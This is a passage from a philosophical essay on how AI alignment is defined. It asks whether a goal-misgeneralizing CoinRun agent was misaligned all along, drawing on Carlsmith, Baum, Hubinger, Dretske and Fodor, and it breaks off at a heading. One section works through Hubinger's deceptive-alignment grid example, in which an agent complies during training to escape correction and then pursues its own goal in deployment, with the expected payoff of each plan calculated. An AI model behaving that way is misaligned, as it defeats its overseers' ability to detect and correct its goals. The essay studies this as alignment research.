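A large set of inputs also makes it harder to decide what counts as bad. Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as a kind of unintended behavior, but designers may not have intentions for every possible input. For example, nobody may have intended a robot to react to an asteroid impact in one way rather than another. He suggests that "unwanted", or "would be unwanted", may work better in such cases. The problem hardly arises for CoinRun, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin wherever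 it was, but it does arise for the maze agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

Practical alignment depends on the inputs a system "will in fact receive." That phrase refers to the future, so a system might meet the standard again once its last troublesome input has passed. In the example of the two copies, if the coins went back to the right-hand end for good, the surviving copy would become practically aligned again with no change to its weights. Counting past inputs as well avoids this result. Carlsmith says that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs, so anyone using the term can state which period the set covers.

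*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* treats full alignment as very desirable, because it does not depend on predicting or controlling the inputs the system receives, but concludes that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. Carlsmith keeps to the lifetime reading in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which focuses on whether AIs will seek power in problematic ways on any input they will in fact receive. There, an AI's goals need only lead to good results given the options, constraints and power it will actually have, which he calls "an importantly lower bar".

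### When the cause of the behavior matters

Both full and practical alignment depend on a system's objectives as well as its behavior, because behavior counts as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with those objectives. For example, if a system trying to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behavior is unintended but not misaligned.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and was trained with a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its losses. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Following the wrong partner looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, while getting stuck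 looks like incompetence. A definition that counts all bad behavior as misalignment includes both failures, but Carlsmith's would probably include only the first.

He has no rigorous way of attributing behavior to objectives, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep. If the distinction fails, he writes, people could stop talking about alignment and consider only unintended or catastrophic behavior. The standard would then be behavioral, but people would still have to choose whether to apply it to actual or possible inputs.

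Paul Christiano's definition of intent alignment depends even more on what is going on inside the agent. An AI is intent aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Carlsmith interprets this as requiring the AI to have something like a hypothesis about what the person wants and to act on it, so wanting the same things as the person is not enough. Presumably nothing in the CoinRun network represents its designers' wishes. If so, the network was not intent aligned even in training, and an agent that found the coin wherever it was placed would not have been either.

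### Relevant, foreseeable and sufficient

More recent definitions tend to treat alignment as a matter of degree. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) starts from an aim, such as safety, legality or the user's intent, and a standard that spells the aim out. An agent is more aligned when a larger proportion of its behavior, in all relevant contexts, meets the standard. It is *perfectly* aligned if all its behavior in all relevant contexts meets the standard, and *realistically optimal* if all its behavior in all foreseeable contexts does. It is *sufficiently* aligned if a sufficient proportion of its behavior meets the standard in a sufficiently wide range of foreseeable contexts.

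The perfect and realistically optimal grades both use the possible-inputs reading, but with different sets of inputs. If the aim is to do what the designers intended, the standard is to collect the coin, and levels with the coin elsewhere are relevant, then the CoinRun agent is not perfectly aligned. Whether it is realistically optimal depends on whether anyone could have foreseen such levels. The researchers did, since they built them. A company whose agent fails after a change in its market may have a better case that the change was unforeseeable, and its agent could then remain realistically optimal despite failing. Baum deliberately leaves foreseeability unspecified in the related definition of safety.

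Sufficient alignment is close to the rate reading, but its definition doesn't specify a distribution over contexts. Without one, a proportion of behavior means little, because it depends on how much weight each context gets. The CoinRun agent almost never fails if the weights match the training levels, but it fails often if every position of the coin counts equally. The definition also has two thresholds, one for the proportion of good behavior and one for the range of contexts, and Baum expects the right thresholds to vary from case to case.

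Baum also distinguishes the outcome of a task from its execution. In his example, an assistant, Adam, books a restaurant table for its user's wedding anniversary. The user gets what he asked for, but Adam may have bribed the staff or threatened the manager to get it. A record of successful bookings would not reveal this. Before choosing a set of situations, a developer therefore has to decide whether b(π, x) depends only on results or also on the means. For ethical alignment, Baum also considers why the agent acts as it does, so that definition covers more than behavior.

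Bakman and colleagues' definition of *static alignment* is an exact version of the possible-inputs reading. A forbidden response that the model would give to a query counts against it even if no one ever sends that query. How strict the standard is depends entirely on which query-response pairs are in the forbidden set.

### Goals that belong to a setting

The two papers that established goal misgeneralization as a subject of experiment define the failure itself, not alignment. Langosco and colleagues state in their Definition 2.1 that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two conditions hold in the test environment. Its reward is low, and on average

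p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The left side is the probability of that trajectory if it came from something pursuing a goal, and the right side is its probability if it came from a mere device that follows fixed rules.

Both conditions concern only the test. The accompanying text assumes that the policy earned a high reward in training, but the definition doesn't mention training, so it doesn't determine whether the policy was aligned then. The word "undergoes" suggests an event, which the retired copy of the CoinRun network never went through. But the formula depends only on the policy and the test environment, so its result is the same for both copies, including the one that nobody tested.

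*Goal Misgeneralization* does include training, but it ties goals to settings. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the behavior there can be viewed as achieving the goal. A goal consistent with the model's behavior in training is a *train goal*, and one consistent with its behavior in the test is a *test goal*. A model may have several of each and need not represent any of them internally. The CoinRun agent's train goals include reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, but only the second of these is a test goal.

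Beyond Definition 2.1, the paper requires that the model still have, in the test setting, the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal. A model has a capability if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. Without this condition, an agent that could no longer do what its designers wanted, but still did something else competently, would count as a case of goal misgeneralization.

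A test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, shows how these definitions apply outside games. The researchers gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Each example contained two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. The intended goal was to compute the answer while asking as few questions as possible. The examples fit equally well with the goal of always asking at least one question before computing the answer.

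Given expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for their values and then answered. These expressions differed from the examples, but Gopher's behavior was still consistent with both goals because they required the same thing. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", which was inconsistent with the intended goal. A distribution shift therefore separates two goals only if it includes situations in which they require different behavior.

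The paper concludes that "there is no unique revealed objective" because goals depend on the setting, meaning that no single goal best describes what a system does everywhere. This fits the indexed verdict, with the setting as the index, but it does not exclude the retrospective verdict. Before the coin moves, the policy's weights already determine how it would behave in the test setting. The definition in the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* ties objectives to settings in the same way.

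### Agreement across distributions

An older pair of terms is closer to the retrospective verdict. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*. It searches possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, its *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is what training rewarded.

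A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly across possible future data from testing, deployment or further training. In one example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. When the doors are later blue and some other objects are red, a robustly aligned agent still goes to the doors, while a pseudo-aligned one goes to the red objects.

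An agent of the second kind was already pseudo-aligned when every door was still red, because the term also covers how the agent would behave on data it had not yet encountered. The retrospective verdict therefore follows from the definition even if nobody ever paints a door blue, and two copies with the same weights would get the same verdict.

But the definition compares objectives, not actions. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. Suppose two networks gave identical outputs for every possible input, one by searching and the other by following a long list of rules. A behavioral definition would have to treat them alike, but only the network that searches has a mesa-objective, so only it could be pseudo-aligned.

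The terms "robustly aligned" and "pseudo-aligned" apply to the CoinRun network only if it contains the kind of search that defines a mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The base objective is the training reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted, but in CoinRun the reward was correct.

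### Which definitions commit to which reading

None of these definitions commits to the record reading, which is the only reading where the CoinRun agent's status changes over time while its weights stay the same. Definitions that specify a set of possible inputs favor the retrospective verdict if the set includes the situations that later caused trouble, while those that tie goals to a setting favor the indexed verdict.

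| Definition | What it counts | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, impact alignment | Actions the agent "doesn't take" | Open |
| Hubinger, intent alignment | The best policy for a goal inferred from behavior | Open until someone names the behavior |
| Hubinger, outer alignment | Performance on all data a model ever encounters | Lifetime, for the data |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, full alignment | Misaligned behavior on any physically possible input | Possible inputs, but the fault must lie in the objectives |
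| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, practical alignment | Misaligned behavior on inputs the system will in fact receive | Lifetime, with the same condition |
| *Scheming AIs* | Problematic power-seeking on inputs the AI will in fact receive | Lifetime |
| Baum, perfect and realistically optimal alignment | All behavior in all relevant, or all foreseeable, contexts | Possible inputs |
| Baum, sufficient alignment | A sufficient proportion of behavior in a wide enough range of contexts | Close to rate, but with no named distribution |
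| Bakman and colleagues, static alignment | Forbidden responses to specified queries | Possible inputs |
| Langosco and colleagues, Definition 2.1 | Trajectories in the test environment | Open about the time before the test |
| *Goal Misgeneralization* | Goals consistent with behavior in training and in the test | None of the four; goals depend on the setting |
| *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | Objectives in training and at deployment | None of the four; objectives depend on the setting |
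| Hubinger and colleagues, robust and pseudo-alignment | Agreement between internal and training objectives | Possible inputs, applied to objectives instead of behavior |
| Christiano, intent alignment | What the AI is trying to do | Open, and not purely behavioral |

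## The case for saying it was misaligned all along

The retrospective verdict on the CoinRun agent can mean either of two things. The *weak retrospective verdict* is that the agent would also have failed if the new situation had come earlier. If the researchers had moved the coin a day sooner, the agent would have run past it then too. The *strong retrospective verdict* is that the agent was already pursuing the proxy goal. Even while it was collecting every coin, it was heading for the right-hand end, where the coin happened to be.

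### What frozen weights prove

For a frozen policy, the weak verdict follows directly because b(π, x) depends on the policy and the situation but not on the date. An agent that ran past the moved coin would have been just as likely to do so in the same level a day earlier.

The proof applies only to the period since the weights last changed. The CoinRun network had different weights for most of its training, so calling it misaligned during that time requires further evidence. If an agent keeps notes, the proof also requires the notes to have been the same.

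The strong verdict does not follow from frozen weights. One frozen network could move right, dodging obstacles and ignoring coins. Another could check whether the coin is next to the end wall, steer toward it if it is, and otherwise just move right. Both would collect every coin in training and run past coins that have been moved, so the weak verdict is true of both. But the second network steered by the coin while the coin was in its usual place, so the strong verdict is false of it.

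Trained agents could plausibly work like the second network. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that learns a separate heuristic for each kind of situation and switches between them, so there may be no single goal that explains everything it does. For example, if the landing pad in a lunar-lander game is always red in training, the agent may learn a rule for firing its thrusters that depends on the color.

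Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which the training data distinguish two goals but the agent's behavior does not. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards the light. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, so the data distinguish the two goals. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, and training selects agents by their output. Suppose someone later cuts the wire and the agent keeps pressing. If its weights are frozen, it would have done the same had the wire been cut earlier. It may have been pursuing button presses all along, or it may have been pursuing light and be unable to tell that the button no longer works.

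### A fault that has not shown itself

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a *disposition*, as McKitrick explains the term in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999). Shattering is its manifestation, and striking the glass is the circumstance that brings it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object doesn't seem to need to actually do anything to have the dispositions it has.

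The argument from dispositions applies this to agents. Whether an agent is aligned depends on what it is disposed to do, and it can have a disposition that it has never shown. Before the test, the CoinRun agent was disposed to run past coins that were not at the right-hand end, so it was already misaligned.

The claim about the CoinRun agent's disposition is unusually secure. On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would do it if those circumstances arose. The philosopher C. B. Martin objected with the example of a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but while it is dead it lacks the disposition to conduct. This objection doesn't apply to the agent, because the approaching conductor causes a change in the wire, whereas moving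 a coin doesn't change frozen weights. Retraining does change the weights, and it can change the agent's dispositions too. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) shows that dispositions "come and go" with the similar example of glassblowers, who can anneal a new joint to make it less fragile.

Protective measures make it harder to judge whether an agent was misaligned all along. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, but many philosophers say that it is still fragile and that the packing only masks its fragility. On this view, if a developer adds a filter that stops the CoinRun agent whenever the coin is in an unfamiliar place, the filter masks the network's misalignment. Others, including Sungho Choi, hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck *without* its packing. They could say that the agent with its filter is not disposed to run past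 coins. The disagreement matters little if the developer states whether the filter counts as part of the agent.

The premise that alignment depends on dispositions is more doubtful, because an agent has many dispositions. The CoinRun agent was also disposed to collect any coin at the right-hand end. And not every disposition to fail makes something defective, since a drinking glass that would break if dropped is still a good drinking glass. The argument therefore needs a reason why the agent's behavior when the coin is moved should decide whether it was aligned. It also supports only the weak verdict, because something can be disposed to fail without trying to fail.

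### One goal for both periods

The argument for saying the agent was misaligned all along is that a single goal explains its behavior both before and after the shift. For the CoinRun agent, that goal is to reach the right-hand end. The rival explanation is that the agent used to pursue the coin and now pursues the right-hand end. This requires two goals and a switch between them, although nothing in the network changed. If we should prefer the explanation that assumes less, the agent's goal was probably to reach the right-hand end from the start.

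A repetition of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) supports this. An agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, the whole difference of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. If so, the test gives little evidence that the agent had a goal of reaching the coin.

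The argument is even more convincing when an agent's beliefs change. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it. It cleans well until it learns the truth. Another of their robots wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans the floor until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A constant goal and a new discovery explain everything this robot did, whereas anyone who says it used to want a clean room has to explain why it suddenly stopped wanting one.

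Actual agents don't always fit a single goal so well. The Monster Gridworld agent trained on short attempts kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but it also collected some apples. *Goal Misgeneralization* places the agent's goal in the test somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. Even the CoinRun agent's behavior fit both "move right" and "move to the wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to separate them. The simpler description of an agent's goal would also be wrong if its network really contained a switch between two rules. The argument makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the CoinRun agent was misaligned all along.

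### Goods that have to be robust

Another argument starts from what makes alignment worth having:

1. Some goods require that we would receive a benefit across a range of circumstances, and not only that we actually receive it.
2. Alignment is a good of this kind.
3. The CoinRun agent would have failed to provide the benefit in circumstances within that range.

If all three premises are true, the agent was not aligned even while it was collecting every coin.

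The philosopher Philip Pettit defended the first premise in his book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) and restated it in a reply to critics, *Defending The Robust Demands of the Good* (2018). His examples are love, honesty and respect, which involve the "thin" benefits of care, truth-telling and restraint respectively. To give you honesty, someone must tell you the truth and also be disposed to tell it in other circumstances. Someone who tells you the truth only because it happens to suit them is therefore not giving you honesty.

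Pettit counts only circumstances in which the reasons for providing the benefit still apply, nothing outweighs them, and the person can still act on them. Within these limits, even extremely improbable circumstances count. A lover's care should survive the discovery that the beloved has a name the lover dislikes, however unlikely that discovery is.

Pettit's limits fit the CoinRun agent surprisingly well. The moved coin is within the range because the designers still wanted the agent to reach it, nothing outweighed that aim, and the agent could still get past the obstacles. An upside-down picture of the game might be outside the range because it could leave the agent unable to play. The limits therefore separate a failure of goals from a failure of capability roughly as researchers do.

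Pettit also holds that a disposition can outlast any opportunity to act on it. A gold-digger is still disposed to sponge off someone after that person's money has gone. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could have been disposed to go past displaced coins even when no coins were displaced. But a disposition need not be stable over time, so an agent could be robustly aligned now and lose that alignment when it is retrained.

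The second premise is the weak one. According to Pettit, we want security, not just good odds, when an outcome depends on another person's will, so we want the law to protect us even from people who wish us well. We settle for better odds against natural threats, which is why we are happy to be vaccinated against a virus. The CoinRun network seems more like the virus than like a lover or friend, because it can't decide to withhold coins. A low failure rate on the levels it is likely to meet may be all we have reason to want from it. Pettit's reasoning applies better to an agent that could work out when cooperation no longer serves its goals.

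His theory is also controversial as an account of human relationships. *On Love's Robustness* (2018) argues that providing care robustly is neither necessary nor sufficient for love. *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that the moral theory he builds on robust goods leads to implausible judgments about value. Neither criticism shows that robustness is unimportant in an AI agent, but the argument can't rest on the analogy with love and honesty alone.

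### An agent that waits for training to end

The claim that an agent was misaligned all along is most convincing when the agent behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and illustrate it with a 3×3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner, with corner A at the top left and corner B at the top right. Training rewards the agent for reaching A in as few steps as possible, but the agent's own goal is to reach B.

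The agent runs through the grid five times, in two training episodes and then three deployment episodes. If it makes a wrong move in a training episode, training replaces its goal, and it goes to A from then on. Nothing modifies it after a deployment episode. The agent knows all this and wants to reach B in as many of the five episodes as possible. It has three plans to compare:

| Plan | Training episodes | Deployment episodes | Visits to B |
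|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B immediately | B, A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Comply once, then go to B | A, B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Comply until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

The agent therefore goes to A twice and then to B three times. With n deployment episodes, an agent that complies during training reaches B n times instead of once, so complying serves its goal better whenever n is at least two. An agent that cared only about the current episode would go to B immediately, and training would correct it. Deceptive alignment thus requires a goal that extends across changes to the weights. The agent must also have some idea of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end.

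The plan fails if the agent can't tell which episode it is in. Suppose it goes to B with the same probability p every time. Its expected number of visits to B is then

p + (1 − p)p + (1 − p)² × 3p = 5p − 7p² + 3p³.

The first two terms cover cases where the agent goes to B in training, which allows only one visit. The last covers an agent that gets through training unmodified. The total is highest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56, although Hubinger and colleagues give about 0.61. At 5/9, the agent would get through both training episodes unmodified only about 20% of the time.

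Both forms of the claim that the agent was misaligned all along are true of the agent that complies until training ends. Its weights never change, because its behavior gives training nothing to correct. If it had believed in the first episode that training was over, it would have gone to B then. Its goal was also B from the start, and it went to A only as a means to that goal. Hubinger and colleagues likewise attribute the underlying problem to the failure to align the agent in the first place, not to the distribution shift.

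An agent that has learned a proxy doesn't make this calculation. Suppose a light always shines at A during training, and another agent learns to go to it. That agent will go to A in all five episodes unless someone moves the light. The deceptive agent goes to B even though the grid looks the same, because nobody will correct it anymore. Moving the light during training would expose the light-seeking agent, and training could then correct it. The deceptive agent would pass that test by going to A.

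*Goal Misgeneralization* points out that a deceptive model must in some sense know that its actions are not what its designers intended, since otherwise it would have no reason to deceive them. Researchers might therefore find that knowledge by examining the model's internal workings, although the model might also learn to hide it from them. Nothing in the CoinRun results suggests deliberate deception. The grid example supports saying that an agent was misaligned all along only if the agent meets the example's conditions.

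### Would anything count as aligned?

Every network is finite and learns from finite data, so some possible input will probably make it behave badly. If one such input is enough for a system to count as misaligned all along, then no system has ever been aligned, and the word "aligned" no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

*Goal Misgeneralization* considers a related objection that the no-free-lunch theorem makes it impossible to guarantee complete robustness. It replies that the worst failures will probably come from models that actively deceive us, and that researchers can target those. This research strategy is sensible, but it does not settle whether the CoinRun agent was aligned.

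A better reply comes from the literature on fragility. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* discusses a concrete block imagined by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman. The block withstands heavy forces but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. Nobody would call it fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass that would survive just one peculiar kind of fall is still fragile. Manley and Wasserman conclude that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of cases where it is dropped.

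Similarly, an agent would be misaligned if it behaved badly in a suitable proportion of the relevant situations, so one strange failure would not be enough. But in the 2023 repetition, the CoinRun agent missed the coin in about 41% of the test levels, and it may have reached the coin by accident in many of the others.

Vetter adds a refinement that matters for policies that assign probabilities to actions. If a kind of fall counted toward fragility only when breaking was certain, an object with a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall would not be fragile. She therefore proposes counting individual, fully specified cases instead of kinds of case. For an agent, this would mean counting possible runs through a level, each specified down to the outcome of every chance event.

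But someone still has to decide which situations are relevant and how much weight each one gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no obvious way to compare proportions among infinitely many cases, and that the suitable proportion depends partly on context. The designers are the best authorities on what they intended, but they are less reliable judges of where people will use an agent, and after a failure they have an interest in counting fewer situations as relevant. The people whom failures would harm should therefore have a say, and the parties should agree on which situations count before anyone relies on the agent.

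This reply keeps the word "aligned" usable, but it narrows the retrospective verdict to "misaligned all along, relative to these situations", which is closer to the indexed verdict.

### Choosing the important difference afterwards

Before 2020, few people testing the assistant that arranged a user's social life would have thought to include a pandemic. They would probably also have overlooked other fixed features that *Goal Misgeneralization* lists, such as cheap and plentiful clean water in developed countries. Any of these could have mattered, and a critic who says after the pandemic that the assistant was misaligned all along already knows which one did.

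Hindsight does not undermine the weak verdict about a particular situation. An engineer who discovers a block's weak corner only after it breaks has still discovered something that was there before. Hindsight becomes a problem when a reviewer uses it to decide which situations were relevant. If the reviewer adds pandemics to the list only because one occurred, then any agent that fails could be called misaligned all along, and we are back to a standard that no agent can meet.

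A general test of relevance avoids this, because nobody needs to know in advance which change will come. A reviewer can use Pettit's limits to ask whether the intended goal still applied after the change and whether the agent could still achieve it. In the pandemic, the user still wanted to see friends and the assistant could have arranged video calls, so the pandemic counts as a relevant change even though nobody predicted it. If the user's calendar software had stopped working, the assistant's failure to book anything would not count against it.

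Researchers could also measure how much this judgment depends on hindsight. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when varied. If an agent fails when almost any of them changes, the particular change that exposed it hardly matters. If it fails for only one in a thousand, it is more like the concrete block.

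### An agent that loses its goal

Perhaps the CoinRun agent really did seek the coin in training and stopped when its input changed. A counterpart to Martin's wire works this way. It is live, but a device makes it dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who touched it would find it dead and might wrongly conclude that it had been dead all along.

When the weights are frozen, a change of input can't remove anything from the network, so whatever stops the agent from seeking the coin must already be in the network. Choi imagines a similar case, a glass with the internal structure of an ordinary fragile glass and another property of its own that would remove that structure if anyone struck it. He argues that this glass is not fragile, although several philosophers disagree. If he is right, an agent whose own weights make it abandon the coin whenever the coin moves was never disposed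 to seek moved coins. The weak verdict still holds, but the strong verdict may not, because the agent may still have been seeking the coin in its usual place.

An online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, is about how likely this is. It begins with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a part of a model that does nothing during training can't become intelligent, so a competent, harmful failure must use machinery that was already active in training. The person who started the discussion wondered whether this means that an agent too far from its training situations to be aligned would also lose its skills. A counterexample would be an agent that fights for one army, then defects to another in a new environment and fights just as well.

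One participant replied that the same machinery may operate in both settings without aiming at the same goal. Another suggested that the abstractions an agent's alignment relies on may stop working before the ones its skills rely on. If so, Christiano's argument supports the claim that the agent's machinery stayed the same, but the strong verdict requires that its goal stayed the same. Suppose an agent recognizes coins only when they are next to a wall. It may have been seeking the coin in every training level, even though it would have run past a coin moved away from the wall at any time since its weights were frozen.

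## The case for saying it was aligned and then became misaligned

An agent that seeks coins only when they are next to a wall does what its designers want on every training level. The CoinRun agent did too, whatever was going on inside it. From this, people who favor the indexed verdict argue that an agent can go from aligned to misaligned when it moves to other levels, even if its weights stay the same.

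### What training behavior leaves open

*Goal Misgeneralization* ties goals to settings using the intentional stance, which explains a system's behavior by treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals. On this approach, the CoinRun agent had at least two goals in training, including getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. Claiming that it was really after the end requires evidence that favors the end over the coin, and the agent's behavior in training provides none.

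Often more than two goals fit an agent's training behavior. The Monster Gridworld agent's training behavior fitted a spectrum of goals, and its test behavior fitted one in the middle. Saying that it had pursued that goal from the start means choosing one point on the spectrum using evidence that arrived later. The training data was enough to tell the goals apart, since the agent gained points for apples and never for shields. An observer could have worked out from the rewards what the designers wanted, but not what the agent had learned, because agents pursuing the wrong goal would also have scored well.

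Training behavior fits other goals as well as the intended one, so this argument supports "aligned in training" only if fitting the intended goal is enough. The argument also relies only on what the agent did on training levels. A behavioral definition can include what the agent would have done on other levels, and that behavior clearly fits the goal of reaching the right-hand end better. Anyone who defends the indexed verdict therefore needs a reason for leaving the other levels out.

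### Instruments and their operating conditions

One reason comes from a comparison with measuring instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a mercury thermometer whose column depends on atmospheric pressure as well as temperature, so it works only at certain background pressures. Its reading may be wrong in a place where the pressure is very different, but that doesn't make the thermometer defective or cast doubt on the readings it gave at home.

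Every instrument needs limits of this kind, as the philosopher Fred Dretske explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). The pointer on a meter carries information about what it measures only if we treat certain things as fixed, such as the stiffness of the spring and the electrical resistance of the leads. Dretske calls these *channel conditions*. Any of them could change, and a prankster could interfere with the meter. But if we counted every such possibility, no instrument would carry information, just as no room would be empty if we counted dust and molecules. An engineer can argue similarly that no agent is aligned if every possible input counts, so we should judge an agent within the conditions it was built for.

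The comparison with a thermometer is a little too favorable to the CoinRun agent, though. Within its operating conditions, a thermometer responds to temperature, so if the pressure stays the same and the room gets warmer, the column rises. Testing whether the CoinRun agent responds to the coin in the same way would require leaving the training distribution, because the coin was always at the end of the level there. The agent is more like a pressure gauge sold as a thermometer in a valley where pressure and temperature always rise and fall together. Its readings would be correct in the valley, but most engineers would still hesitate to call it a good thermometer.

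The seller could argue that the gauge in the valley was measuring temperature because that was its job. According to the encyclopedia, people can use the same column of mercury to measure either temperature or pressure, and its function determines which it measures. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's job was to collect coins, and it did. This is a fair point about success, but we can't infer what a device responds to from its job.

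Ordinary speech allows both answers. People say that a road map was accurate until a bypass opened, not that it was inaccurate all along. But if a cashier steals on the first day the security camera is broken, people don't say that the cashier was honest until then. "Aligned" seems to work more like "accurate" for a small network that runs to the right, and more like "honest" for an agent that can tell when nobody is watching.

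### Dretske on what a child learns

In the 1980s, philosophers had a dispute about meaning that closely resembles the one about alignment. According to causal theories of mental content, a mental symbol is about dogs because dogs cause it. These theories have trouble explaining mistakes, a difficulty known as the *disjunction problem*. If a fox in poor light also causes the symbol, why is this a mistake, and not a correct response to something that is a dog or a fox?

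Dretske's theory is based on information. A signal carries the information that something is a bird only if, given what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is a bird is 1 with the signal and less than 1 without it. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske had to explain how beliefs can be.

His answer was that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period. Suppose an adult teaches a child to recognize birds by showing the child birds and other things and giving feedback. When the child can reliably pick out the birds, the child's brain has developed a structure that responds to the information that something is a bird, and the structure now means that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

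### Fodor's reply

Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) called this move "ingenious but hopeless". His example used letters, but the objection applies directly to the child. If an airplane had flown past during the lessons, the child would presumably have said "bird" then too, since an airplane was enough to produce the word later. Dretske's theory is about lawful connections, which cover what would have happened as well as what did. The lessons therefore connected the word with things that are birds *or airplanes*, and that is what the word meant. So the child is right to call an airplane a "bird" later, and the theory fails to explain the error it was supposed to explain.

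Dretske could hardly reply that only the actual lessons count, because, as Fodor points out, he had taken the opposite view when discussing an imaginary planet where two liquids both pass for water. He held that if someone there learns the word "water" from samples of only one liquid, their beliefs about water apply to either liquid, because the other would have produced the same response.

Another possible reply is that the teacher would have corrected the child for calling an airplane a bird, but not for calling a sparrow one. Fodor didn't think Dretske would accept this, because the meaning would then depend on what the teacher intended rather than on how the symbol was connected to the world. Fodor couldn't accept it either, because he wanted to explain how anything comes to have meaning or purpose in the first place, without assuming a teacher who already had intentions.

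The learning period raises other difficulties. Fodor could see no principled point at which learning stops, and he noted that the theory does not allow innate symbols to be false. Cohen's *Information and Content* adds Barry Loewer's example of a child who has only seen pictures of aardvarks but can apparently still learn that "aardvark" refers to the animal and not to the pictures.

The idea that a concept's history fixes its meaning has survived in other forms. Jesse Prinz, inspired by Dretske's learning period, holds that a concept can mean only something that helped cause it to arise, which he calls its incipient cause (described in Artiga 2012). This seems to rule out the airplane as part of the concept's meaning, whatever the child would have said about it, because the airplane had no part in forming the child's concept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey concludes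 that there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that determine meaning from the others.

### How well the precedent fits

Dretske's view resembles the indexed verdict, because it treats the lessons as a success and the child's response to the airplane as a later failure. Fodor's objection that the child would have responded to an airplane even during the lessons resembles the retrospective verdict, since the CoinRun agent would likewise have run past a moved coin during training.

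But Fodor concludes that the child made no mistake, whereas on the retrospective verdict the agent was at fault all along. The conclusions differ because the child's own responses set the standard in the theory Fodor attacks, while an agent's designers set the standard for its alignment. Neither philosopher could use the teacher's intentions, but their counterpart here is what the designers wanted. Running past the coin is a failure by that standard on either verdict, but what the designers wanted doesn't show what the agent was pursuing before its circumstances changed.

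The indexed verdict also differs from Dretske's view that "bird" still means *bird* when an airplane triggers it, because a supporter of the indexed verdict can say that an agent's goal varies with the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar possibility, again from Fodor, that a symbol could mean *dog* in good light but *dog or fox* in bad light. A causal theorist has to rule this out, but someone who indexes goals to settings can accept the equivalent for agents.

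The most important difference is that the child's lessons included no airplanes, while every training level had a right-hand end. Prinz's condition therefore can't exclude the proxy goal on the basis of the agent's learning history, since the coin and the end were both present while the agent learned.

Dretske discusses a case much closer to CoinRun. All the water a child learns from contains oxygen, so why does the child's concept mean *water* and not *contains oxygen*? He replies that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. If the child doesn't call these water, the child had not become sensitive to oxygen, even though it was present in every sample. On this view, the concept's meaning depends on which properties cause the child's response.

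Moving the coin was the same kind of test, and the CoinRun agent generally went to the end of the level. By Dretske's reasoning about water, it had learned to respond to the end, or perhaps to the wall there, rather than to the coin. So his test for what a learner has learned favors the retrospective verdict, even though the learning period he describes looks like a precedent for the indexed one.

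### Plus, quus and the third answer

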